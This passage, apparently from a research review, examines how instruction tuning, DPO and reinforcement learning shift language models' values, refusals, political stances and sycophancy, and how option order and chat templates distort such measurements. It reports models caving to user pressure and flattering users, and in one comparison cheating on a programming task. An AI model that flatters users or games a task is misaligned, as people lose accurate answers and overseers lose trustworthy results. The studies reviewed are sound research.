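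Bhatia and colleagues say that their test of several β values confirmed their account. This is possible in a short run. *Gradient-Gated DPO* gives the weight of each pair's update as βσ(−βΔ), which equals β/2 at the start of training, when Δ is 0. A larger β therefore makes the first updates larger, so a run that stops early or takes small steps could show more movement. In general, though, their description has the direction wrong, and raising β usually makes a model's values change less.

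### What remains of earlier training

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* also tested how easily later training can remove a model's preference. The researchers trained 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democratic majority answers ranged from almost none to almost complete. They then trained each copy again on new mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers.

A second round of instruction tuning largely erased the effect of the first. A roughly balanced mixture, with 40% to 60% of the answers from one side, brought a copy to equal agreement with both parties, whatever its earlier preference. With DPO, a balanced mixture left the copies close to their earlier preferences, and a copy with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to reach balance. In some training sequences that included GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares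 several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, no mixture could restore the balance.

The shift that a preference dataset produces therefore depends on what the model learned before. Two models with equal scores can also differ in ways the score doesn't show. Among the copies that agreed with Democrats after two stages of training, some had been neutral after the first stage and others had already agreed with Democrats. When prompted to choose the Republican answer, the formerly neutral copies switched on 39% of the questions where they had given the Democratic one, while the others switched on 14%.

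### Preferences inherited by reward models

Reward models, too, usually start as existing language models, which developers then train on people's preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the original model's leanings survive this training. They studied ten leading open reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, Google's family of open models.

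The researchers wrote 54 versions of a simple question, half positive ("What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?") and half negative (asking for the worst thing). They had each reward model score words from a psychological dictionary as answers. The dictionary sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals (success, ability, freedom), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship). For the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions, as expected if the scores reflect each model's preferences. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

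The contrast is relative, since the Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words on average among the ten highest-scoring words (3.67 against 2.33). The Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma language models gave to these words, including the versions with no post-training, which is good evidence that the difference began in base training. But developers also train reward models on different preference data, so Christian and colleagues used identical data and settings to train two of their own, one from Llama 3.2 3B and one from Gemma 2 2B. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, more data reduced the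 gap further, and bringing the two models close together took roughly 100,000 pairs.

That number applies to one pair of models and one contrast between values. A reward model based on Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and training on 100,000 preference pairs did not close its gap with the others. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, but the developer used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

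In PPO, the language model learns to maximise the reward model's score, so a reward model that favours freedom over love could pass on this preference even if the people who judged the answers didn't share it. Christian and colleagues tested only reward models, so the size of this effect in a finished assistant is unknown. Their use of single-word answers is a further limitation, because accuracy and clarity also affect the score of a full answer about immigration, and a slight preference for words about freedom may make little difference.

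### Side effects of training in one value

Training a model to be more empathetic may also change it in other ways. Arora and colleagues studied this with 15 values, including empathy, honesty, deception and violence. They combined four existing preference datasets, used a language model to list the values expressed in each answer, and kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed the target value. They marked that answer as preferred even if the original judge had rejected it, which had happened in more than half of the empathy pairs.

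They then trained base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B and Mistral Nemo 12B with DPO, and had the models write about 212 political issues. The models often expressed related values along with the target value. Training for creativity also brought out innovation, and training for justice brought out fairness. Some of this is probably overlap between the labels, since a scorer that finds justice in a text will often find fairness there too.

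The effects on safety are harder to explain by overlapping labels. Models trained for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more harmful requests than the original models, and those trained for violence or deception refused fewer. Training for creativity reduced refusals even more, perhaps because a model that treats every request as a creative challenge is less inclined to turn one down. Training for any of the 15 values also made models sound more human. They expressed more empathy and more often validated the user's feelings and opinions, which the researchers connect with sycophancy.

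The system prompt may have contributed to these side effects, because the trained models were told to express the target value during these tests and the original models were not. In tuned models, the prompt accounted for most of the increase in how often they expressed that value. OLMo 2's fully tuned version expressed it in 2.7% of its answers originally, 3.9% after training alone, 53.8% with the prompt alone and 56.4% with both. Training alone had a larger effect on the base models, raising Mistral's figure from 1.6% to 10.5%. We can't tell how much of these side effects would remain without the prompt, because there are no separate results for refusals and human-like language after training alone.

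The increase in validation for all 15 values also suggests a shared cause that has little to do with any particular value. For example, the models could have learned a warmer style from the preference datasets as a whole. Training another model on randomly selected pairs from the same datasets would test this.

Training had only a small effect on the tuned models even though Arora and colleagues had selected pairs that differed in the target value, so such a difference is evidently not enough to produce a large shift. Their pairs probably differed less sharply than the synthetic pairs about immigration, since human annotators found the target value in only 77% of the chosen answers they checked, and in only 38% for empathy. Arora and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights (a method known as LoRA), whereas Bhatia and colleagues updated the whole model.

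### From small open models to commercial training

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so experiments with open models are often the only way to change one part of training and observe the result. If such an experiment shows that two instruction datasets can push the same base model in different directions on immigration, although neither was designed to do so, then a company's instruction data could also shift its model's stances unintentionally.

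These experiments are much weaker evidence about which stage matters most in a commercial model. Ordinary preference data changed stances little because the chosen and rejected answers mostly took similar stances, but a company might use pairs that differ more. If its guidelines told raters to prefer balanced answers to one-sided ones, for example, the two answers would often differ in stance, and preference training could have a large effect. Companies also combine many datasets and may repeat the stages, while most of these experiments used one or two datasets in a fixed order.

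Size is another difference, since the trained models had between 1 and 13 billion parameters. There is some evidence that larger models do not lose their inherited leanings more easily. When Christian and colleagues compared tuned Llama and Gemma models of up to 70 billion parameters, the gap between "freedom" and "love" generally grew with size.

One result does come from commercial training. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions built from their base models using only the instruction tuning in Gemini's own recipe. The released models had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two sets behaved much alike in moral dilemmas, in refusing requests and in how often they cheated on a programming task. This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning sets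 most of a model's stances.

Google DeepMind's researchers did not expect this result, and they warn against applying it to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. The tests measured safety, so the later stages could still have changed the models' political stances or the priority they give to different values. Similar behaviour also doesn't prove that the later stages have no influence. If some of the instruction data came from earlier Gemini models that had been through every stage, the new models could have learned the effects of reinforcement learning by imitating those earlier models. Outsiders can examine the stages separately only when a developer releases the checkpoints between them.

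## Released models followed stage by stage, and the part played by refusals

Ettinger and colleagues released checkpoints from several stages of Olmo 3's training. The model card *Olmo 3 7B Instruct DPO* lists separate downloads for the base model and later stages, and the training data and code are also public. Researchers can therefore ask every checkpoint the same questions, find the stage during which the answers changed, and examine the data used in that stage.

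Researchers can also repeat a stage with different data. OLMo 2 began to give harmful answers during DPO. In *probe based data attribution*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire ranked the preference pairs by how strongly they seemed to encourage this behaviour. They removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, or swapped the chosen and rejected answers in them, and ran DPO again from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint. The retrained models gave fewer harmful answers to 120 test requests. This ties the behaviour to particular training examples, which a comparison of base and final models can't do.

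Comparing checkpoints doesn't completely isolate a stage's effect, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* acknowledges this limit in its own experiments, since a single sequence of stages can't separate a stage's own effect from inherited ones. If DPO makes Olmo 3 refuse less, it does so after instruction tuning has taught the model to refuse, and the same data might have no effect on a model that never refused. Released checkpoints offer no neutral starting point, so for *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), researchers trained their own. They had a language model remove every instruction example relevant to any of 66 values, then tuned base models on 19,748 of the remaining examples.

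### Olmo 3's values at five checkpoints

Sun, Conmy and Engels followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model through five checkpoints: the base model, one after each of two stages of instruction tuning, one after DPO and one after reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning has two stages because the Instruct model builds on the instruction-tuned version of Think, the variant that reasons at length before answering.

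Every checkpoint answered the 43,960 requests described earlier, each of which set two of 265 values against each other. The judge's scores, from 0 to 6 for each value, were used to compute one Bradley–Terry ranking of the values per checkpoint.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From* reports that the ranking of values changed most in the Instruct part of instruction tuning and in DPO, less in the Think part, and least in reinforcement learning. The paper loosely sorts the values into safety-related ones, such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness", and others, such as "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure". The safety-related values rose in instruction tuning, which included data compiled specifically for safety, and fell in DPO.

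The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning changed little because it rewarded only answers a program could check. This is doubtful, since Ettinger and colleagues extended that stage to general chat. A simpler possibility is that the chat rewards didn't favour any of these values over the others.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues provide a separate check in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026). They gave the 7B checkpoints harmful requests from two public collections, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and had a language model judge whether each answer gave real help. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

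| Model and test | Base | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, SORRY-Bench | 39.0 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Instruct, AILuminate | 35.4 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, SORRY-Bench | 39.0 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 7.6 |
| Think, AILuminate | 35.4 | 13.8 | 18.2 | 15.3 |

Unsafe answers became more common after DPO in all four rows. On AILuminate, which has 1,200 requests, both rises are too large to be sampling noise. On SORRY-Bench, which has 436 requests, the rise for Instruct is about ten answers and could be chance. However, SORRY-Bench's own judge, which counts more answers as helping with the request, recorded a rise from 14.2% to 24.9% for the same two checkpoints.

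The table also gives context for the fall in safety-related values. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* concludes that the final model doesn't prioritise safety much, yet Latif and colleagues found that it still gave safe answers to at least 90% of harmful requests. Both results can be true because a ranking only compares values with each other, and many of the 43,960 requests are borderline, like the question about recovering deleted files. A model can become much more willing to answer those while still refusing the worst ones.

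### One habit behind many values

For some values, the sample reply with the top score of 6 is consistently a refusal. For example, a reply can favour "intellectual property rights" very strongly by turning the request down. The researchers gave every value a refusal score, the share of its top-rated sample replies that are refusals. When this score is high, a model can win contests for the value by declining to answer.

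Suppose, for example, that a checkpoint refuses 40% of the requests that set intellectual property rights against playfulness. Intellectual property rights wins whenever the model refuses, and 30% of the time when it answers, so it wins 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30, or 58%, of the comparisons. If DPO cuts refusals to 10% and changes nothing else, that share falls to 37%, and the difference between the two Bradley–Terry strengths goes from +0.32 to −0.53. The same would happen to every other value with a high refusal score, so a drop in refusals alone could look like a change in dozens of values.

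To see how common the problem is, the researchers correlated the value rankings of 12 leading commercial and open models with the refusal scores. Many of the correlations were strong. They were positive for Anthropic's Claude models, which ranked refusal-linked values high, and negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which ranked them low. Much of the apparent difference in character between Claude and Grok 4 on this test may therefore be a difference in how readily each model refuses.

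A refusal can still express a value. A model that refuses a request for a pirated textbook protects copyright, whatever the reason. But the refusal might come from a general habit of avoiding requests that sound risky, in which case it would be a poor guide to how the model treats copyright when it does answer.

### The test without refusals

The researchers therefore built a second version of the test. They changed the generation instructions to produce requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not refuse, and had the sample replies written without refusals. Every value's refusal score on the new test is zero by design, so they compared the new results with the refusal scores from the old test.

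The correlation weakened but didn't disappear. Values that had depended on refusing in the old test still tended to rise and fall together in the new one. The researchers attribute this to a broader safety factor, which would mean that training had changed more than whether the model answers. A cautious model might, for instance, add more warnings or tell more users to see a doctor, and a judge could count both towards several values.

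Refusals can still affect the new test. The researchers chose requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would answer, but an Olmo checkpoint may refuse some of them. The requests are also milder, so the test covers fewer of the borderline cases where a change in refusals matters most.

### Predicting the shift from the training data

If DPO reinforces whatever distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, it should be possible to predict the change in values from the preference data alone. Sun, Conmy and Engels tried this using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. For each preference pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one, and averaged the differences over the dataset. From the sample replies in the value test, they also calculated a direction for each value. The predicted change in value c is

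$$\hat{\Delta}_c = \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[ a(\text{chosen}_i) - a(\text{rejected}_i) \big] \right) \cdot u_c$$

Here N is the number of pairs, a(·) gives the activations for an answer, and u_c is the direction for value c. The dot product is large when the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones in the direction of that value. The researchers used it only to rank the values, not as an absolute measure, because a dataset may line up with all 265 directions for some general reason.

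The predicted ranking for Olmo 3's DPO stage had a Spearman correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. Sun and colleagues think the method was probably detecting something simpler than changes in 265 separate values, since most of the change in DPO came from Olmo refusing less. Anyone who knew that refusals would fall could have made a fair prediction by sorting the values by refusal score. The method still adds information, because refusal scores can't show whether refusals will rise or fall, and in some of the other training runs it predicted the changes better than refusal scores.

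The method predicted that DPO on the preference dataset HH-Harmless would make Olmo safer, because the chosen answers are safer than the rejected ones, but Olmo became less safe. Even the chosen answers were far less safe than those the instruction-tuned Olmo would have written, and the method did not account for Olmo's own answers. Training on a preference dataset can therefore move a model in the opposite direction from the one its labels favor.

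In another experiment, the researchers ran DPO on a smaller set of preference pairs, then repeated it with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The swapped pairs, which favoured refusals, produced larger and more regular changes than the original pairs. If only the contrast within each pair mattered, the changes should have been equal in size and opposite in direction. Evidently, it was easier to push this checkpoint further towards refusing than to undo the effects of instruction tuning.

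The method also worked with only 1% of the data, which suggests the influence on values is spread throughout these datasets. For instruction tuning, a simpler comparison of the texts' meanings usually gave better predictions than activations did. One exception was training on faulty code, which lowered some safety-related values. Nothing in the meaning of ordinary coding requests suggested this, but the activations predicted it moderately well. The researchers call their results across all the training runs "somewhat inconclusive".

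### A preference that refusals can't explain

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, used a test that gives the model no chance to refuse. The prompt is a message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide whether they request a harmless task or a harmful one. The message stops just before the result. Nguyen recorded the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word, using 400 prompts built from ten harmless and ten harmful tasks. Each pair of tasks appeared in both orders and with both assignments of heads and tails, so that any general bias toward one word or toward the first task would cancel out.

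A model that only predicts text should treat the coin as fair, and most base models nearly did. Tuned models usually favoured the result that led to the harmless task. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, gave that result about 83% of the probability on average. This is odd, because post-training normally teaches a model only what the assistant should write, and the coin result is part of the user's message.

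In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the preference was close to zero in the base model and after instruction tuning, and appeared at DPO. In Olmo 3 32B Think, it didn't appear at any stage. Nguyen suggests that the preference data explain the difference. The Instruct pairs compare chat answers, so they rank how an assistant behaves. The Think pairs compare answers from a 32-billion-parameter model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so they mainly rank the quality of reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but the two models also had different instruction tuning, and nobody has yet tested the explanation by swapping the preference data.

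This result may be compatible with the value rankings, in which DPO made Olmo less concerned with safety, because the models differ in size and the two tests measure different things. A model could come to expect harmless requests and still answer more of the harmful ones it receives. The comparison by Latif and colleagues suggests these are separate effects, because unsafe answers increased after DPO in both Instruct and Think, but the preference for harmless tasks appeared only in Instruct. Preference pairs that rank reasoning can apparently weaken refusals without teaching any preference between tasks.

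### Sycophancy and the stage that gets the blame

Researchers have often blamed preference training for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* with three open model families and three kinds of sycophancy. The table shows the scores for Olmo 3 7B, in percent.

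| Behaviour | Base | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. In all nine, the instruction-tuned model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy mostly comes from base training and instruction tuning.

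The 92% figure overstates the case because it compares score levels instead of changes. On the opinion test, the Olmo base model's score was already 88% of the score after DPO. Of the total rise of 21.9 points, instruction tuning contributed 8.0, DPO 2.2 and reinforcement learning 11.7, even though reinforcement learning hardly affected the value rankings. Part of that rise could come from the scoring, which drops answers that don't take a clear side, so a model that takes sides more often is scored on a different set of answers.

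Instruction tuning clearly had the largest effect on advice, raising the score by 31 points. On factual questions it lowered the score, and the later stages reversed part of that improvement. So no single stage, including preference training, accounts for most of the problem in these models.

Preference training may also have increased sycophancy indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the instruction data came from commercial models that had already been through preference training. An open model could learn sycophancy by imitating them, and the increase would then appear during instruction tuning.

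Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed a similar behaviour through 741 checkpoints of 30 models. They presented a short moral story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. They then measured how much more often the model reversed that verdict after the user disagreed than after a neutral remark. In Olmo 3 7B, the difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps late in base training, when the training mix began to include instruction data. A comparison that began with the finished base model would not have shown this rise. Over all of post-training, the difference typically changed by only 0.11, up or down.

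Base training accounts for most of the average tendency to give in to pressure, but instruction tuning and DPO largely determine which stories a model gives in on. Huang and Cai tested how well each earlier checkpoint predicted those stories for the final Olmo 3 Instruct model. A score of 0 means that the checkpoint's reactions to pressure didn't improve the prediction beyond what its answers without pressure provided, and 1 means a perfect prediction. Checkpoints from base training scored at most 0.15, the instruction-tuned checkpoint 0.53 and the DPO checkpoint 0.92.

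### Instruction tuning in Gemini

Google DeepMind found that instruction tuning alone gives Gemini models much the same safety properties as the full training recipe. It also measured how often both versions refused harmless requests that only sound dangerous, and used language models to check their answers and reasoning on 50,000 anonymised user requests for unwanted behaviour. The overall rates were similar, but here too averages can hide differences on individual questions, since two models can refuse equally often but refuse different requests.

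The comparison also has no results for the base models, so it can't separate the effect of base training from that of instruction tuning. Its title attributes the effect to instruction tuning, while the text more carefully attributes it to the two combined. The data do show that the later stages made little difference to these averages. This narrower result is still useful to a developer deciding where to intervene.

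### Why the studies point to different stages

Some of the disagreement comes from the training data. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference data changed stances little, because the two answers in a pair usually took similar positions. They could still differ in how readily they comply with a risky request. DPO might then make a model refuse less without changing its position on immigration, so the findings that preference training changes little and that it makes a model less safe could both be true of the same dataset.

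The results also depend on which behaviour researchers measure, even within one developer's models. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared the probabilities of stereotyped sentences with those of matching sentences that reverse the stereotype. The smallest OLMo 2 model acquired most of its bias in the first 7% of base training, and post-training hardly changed the overall level. Refusals can't affect this test because the model doesn't answer anything. In *RoleConflictBench* (2025), by contrast, OLMo 2's preference for benevolence in family conflicts rose from 37% in the base model to 64% after instruction tuning and 83% in the final version. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found no systematic change in Olmo 3's choices between gambles from either DPO or reinforcement learning.

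The effect of a training stage also depends on the model it starts from. Ettinger and colleagues trained some variants by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. When Latif and colleagues gave these variants the SORRY-Bench requests, the one trained on general chat gave unsafe answers to 55.7%, compared with 39.0% for the base model. The one trained to follow precise instructions gave unsafe answers to only 10.3%. In the Instruct model, which had already been through instruction tuning and DPO, reinforcement learning changed the figure by 1.4 percentage points. The small effect that Sun and colleagues found for this stage therefore reflects its place at the end of Olmo 3's training and is a poor guide to how reinforcement learning affects values in general.

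## Base models that do not answer, and answers that follow option order

When a value shift is measured by comparing scores from before and after post-training, the earlier score is usually less reliable, because a base model only continues the text, while a tuned model has learned to answer questions. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models given an instruction tend to repeat it, add further questions, supply background, or answer it badly. After a poll question about immigration, a base model might write the next question of the poll.

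Tuned models can have the opposite problem, responding to a text when they are meant to continue it. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of existing texts to continue. The base models did so without instructions, but the tuned models tended to summarise the text, rate it or answer questions in it until they were given a system prompt with instructions to continue it. Base and tuned models can therefore perform different tasks when given the same input. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used identical prompts and the same judge for both versions of Qwen2.5-32B, which rules out differences in procedure but doesn't guarantee that both versions treated the prompts as questions.

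Researchers often record the probabilities a base model assigns to the option letters instead of reading its written answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that base models follow instructions so poorly that their written completions are hard to interpret. But a model assigns probabilities to the letters after any text, so this method produces a score even if the question had no effect on the model's output.

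### Forty-three models and a census form

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) examined these probabilities in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions cover topics such as sex, health insurance and employment.

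In the census data, answers to the question about sex split almost evenly, while most people answered "no" when asked if they had given birth in the past year. The base models' answers were about equally spread out on both questions, and the spread depended mainly on model size.

To find out why, the researchers presented the options in every possible order (up to a limit of 5,000), keeping the letters in alphabetical order, and measured each model's preference for the letter A:

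$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

P(A) is the average probability of choosing A over all the orders, and k is the number of options. The A-bias is 0 for a model that responds only to content, because every answer appears next to A equally often, and 0.75 for a model that always picks A from four options. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer often chose A almost every time.

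When the researchers replaced the label B with I, the small models favoured I instead of A. "A" and "I" are both English words that often begin a sentence, and "I" does so more often. The small models were probably writing a likely next word, as base training had taught them to.

Averaging over all the answer orders cancels the letter bias. After averaging, the base models, whatever their size, gave the answers to each question nearly equal probabilities. This doesn't mean that the models held balanced views. A model that always picks A will also give each of four answers exactly 25% after averaging, because each answer carries the letter A in a quarter of the orders.

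Instruction tuning made the models' averaged answers vary more from question to question, so the content had some effect, but it left their A-bias about as strong as in the base models. The tuned models' answers were still closer to equal probabilities than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to equal probabilities on only 6 of the 25 questions.

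When a census question refers to "this person's sex" but the prompt describes no person, equal probabilities are arguably the best answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with around 1,500 questions from US opinion polls and 2,300 from international surveys, including the World Values Survey. Again, the answers of every model they tested were closer to equal probabilities than to the answers of any human group. The groups that the models seemed to represent best were simply those whose own answers were most evenly spread, which in the US polls included moderates and people on low incomes.

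They suggest that the shift towards the views of liberal Americans in OpenAI's tuned models could be an artefact of the same biases. They can't confirm this from their data because they left OpenAI's models out of the opinion tests on grounds of cost. Santurkar and colleagues, who reported the shift, found that their results held when they changed the order of the options.

### Do newer models answer?

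Three newer base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) did no better in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. The options had numbers instead of letters, and all three models chose the first option for at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. The researchers did not consider these answers value preferences and left them out of the analysis.

Other base models respond to the content of a question. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked four pairs of base and tuned models whether they supported or opposed policies from a large survey of US voters. They ran every model five times with "Support" listed first and five times with "Oppose" first. The base version of Mistral Nemo always chose whichever word came first, so the researchers excluded that pair. The base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and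 Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time.

In all three remaining pairs, tuning moved the answers to the left. On the 2022 survey, where the average strong Democrat scores about −3 and the average strong Republican about +4, the shifts were 2.9 points for Falcon, 1.0 for Llama and 3.4 for Qwen. This adds three model families to the evidence for a liberal tilt, which had come mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic.

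A model that gives the same answer in both option orders is not simply choosing the first option, but it may still favour a particular word. A model that answers "Support" to every policy would give the same answers in both orders. If the survey contains similar numbers of liberal and conservative policies, that model would also express a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative positions and score near the political centre. Aldahoul and colleagues found such a mix in the base models, most of which scored near the centre. The share of "Support" answers would show whether the base models were doing this. This doubt applies least to Llama, because its base version was already clearly left of centre in 2022. Llama's shift is also the smallest of the three.

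Option order still affects tuned models. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a small tuned Phi-3 model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports order effects in Gemma, Mistral and Llama models on 134 opinion questions with four options, though the effect on Gemma was modest. Training on surveys may reduce these effects. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports that shuffling the options lowered scores by only 0.02 to 0.08 for a Llama 3 8B Instruct model already trained to predict survey answers.

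*RBCorr* (2026) reports that, on questions that were not about values, tuned models spread their choices over the labels more evenly than base models do. This seems to conflict with the census study. But when questions have correct answers, a model that gets more of them right will also use the labels more evenly, if the correct answers are evenly distributed among the labels. The same may not happen on questions about immigration.

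Order sensitivity varies so much between models and kinds of training that we can't assume its effect cancels out when we subtract one checkpoint's score from another's.

### How a score can fall without opposed values

In an earlier example, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people chose the four options of a question. The Wasserstein distance in the OpinionQA score is the sum of the differences between people's and the model's running totals, counted from the first option. The running totals are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90 for people, and 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 for a model that gives every option 25%. The differences add up to 0.50, so the score is 1 − 0.50/3, or 0.83.

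| Model's answers | Distance | Score | Average position (people: 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% for each option | 0.5 | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| Always the first option, the most common human answer | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, the reverse of the human answers | 1.0 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| Always the last option | 2.0 | 0.33 | 4.0 |

The second and third models have the same score, although one always agrees with the largest group of people and the other reverses the whole distribution. If training lowers a model's score from 0.83 to 0.67, the score alone can't show which of these happened. The average position distinguishes the two cases, so both measures are worth reporting.

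The base model's starting score also depends on how the researchers handle option order. Suppose a base model always picks option A. It scores 0.67 with the options in survey order, 0.77 averaged over that order and its reverse, and 0.83 averaged over all 24 orders. If the tuned model always picks the most common human answer, wherever it appears, it scores 0.67 under all three methods. The measured shift between the same two models is then 0, −0.10 or −0.17, depending on the method.

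Comparisons between groups can mislead in the same way. Suppose a second group's answers are 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. The base model, which gives every option equal probability, scores 0.93 against this group and 0.83 against the first. The tuned model scores 0.57 against the second group and 0.67 against the first. Because the base model favored no option, this reversal does not show that training moved the model from the second group's views to the first group's.

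Tuned models' answers can be more concentrated than people's or more evenly spread. *SocioBench* (2025) compared answers to ten survey questions on family and health, and found that Llama 3.3 70B's were more concentrated than people's and Qwen3 32B's were more even.

### Prompts that differ between checkpoints

Developers usually train an assistant with a chat template, which uses fixed markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Base models normally receive plain text, sometimes with a cue such as the "Response:" that Bhatia and colleagues add. If the tuned model receives its template and the base model doesn't, the measured shift combines the effects of training and format.

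*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) separated the two for eight pairs of models with up to nine billion parameters. The models received questions about themselves, and a judge model recorded how often they denied having feelings or abilities ("disclaimers") and how often they claimed to have experiences.

| | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
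| Claims of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Disclaimers rise by 41 points, of which 24 appear without any change of format and 17 come from adding the template. For claims of experience, the template changes even the direction of the effect. Tuning appears to make these claims almost three times as common when both versions receive plain text, but to nearly eliminate them when the tuned model has its template.

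Questions about a model's own nature may be unusually sensitive to the template, because many training conversations contain stock replies to them. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), tuned Qwen2.5 models matched a reference ranking better than their base versions both with and without the template, though the size of the difference changed.

The template may also account for some of the concentration in tuned models' answers, which is the best-supported change from tuning. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) asked models for a metaphor about time. With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the same models also compared time to mirrors, architects, currency and shadows.

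*LLM DNA* (2025) found that leaving out the template made it slightly easier to detect related models from their outputs, and recommends doing so for a fairer comparison. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the weights, but people normally use a tuned model with its template, so a plain-text result may describe behaviour that no user sees. Testing the tuned model both ways takes little extra work and shows how much of the shift comes from the format.

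### Letters that disagree with written answers

Recording letter probabilities helps with base models but can misrepresent tuned ones. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that in tuned models the most probable letter often doesn't match the answer the model then writes. A tuned model may begin with "Sure" or "As an AI", so the option letters together get only a small part of the probability for the first word. Rescaling the letter probabilities hides this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that for most questions, none of the five most probable first tokens from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was an option letter until they told the models to respond with a single letter.

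Letter choices and written answers can also change at different points in training. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism. They then told the models to answer from the other side and averaged the letter probabilities over both orders of the options. At some checkpoints, the models no longer chose the requested option but could still argue for it in their own words, so a researcher who recorded only letters would have dated the loss too early. With more training, the models' ability to argue for the option declined too.

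### Assistant text in base training

Recent base models may already have learned from a good deal of assistant text, so a "before" score may not show the model without assistant training. The web contains many chatbot conversations, and developers sometimes add instruction data on purpose, as with Olmo 3. Milička and colleagues compare OpenAI's older davinci-002 to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which scientists value because it is free of fallout. They can't rule out that newer base models, such as Llama's, were trained on other models' output.

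The 12% of disclaimers from Maczan's base models could result from such text, although questions about being a computer program would prompt some disclaimers anyway. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related issue. Some Qwen base models improved on mathematics tests even when researchers rewarded them at random, probably because their undisclosed training data contained similar problems.

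If a base model's pretraining data already included assistant text, a shift measured from that model shows only what post-training added, not the total effect of assistant text. Using an older base model doesn't solve this, because the models trained on the least assistant text are also likely to be the worst at answering questions.

### Ways to get a usable baseline

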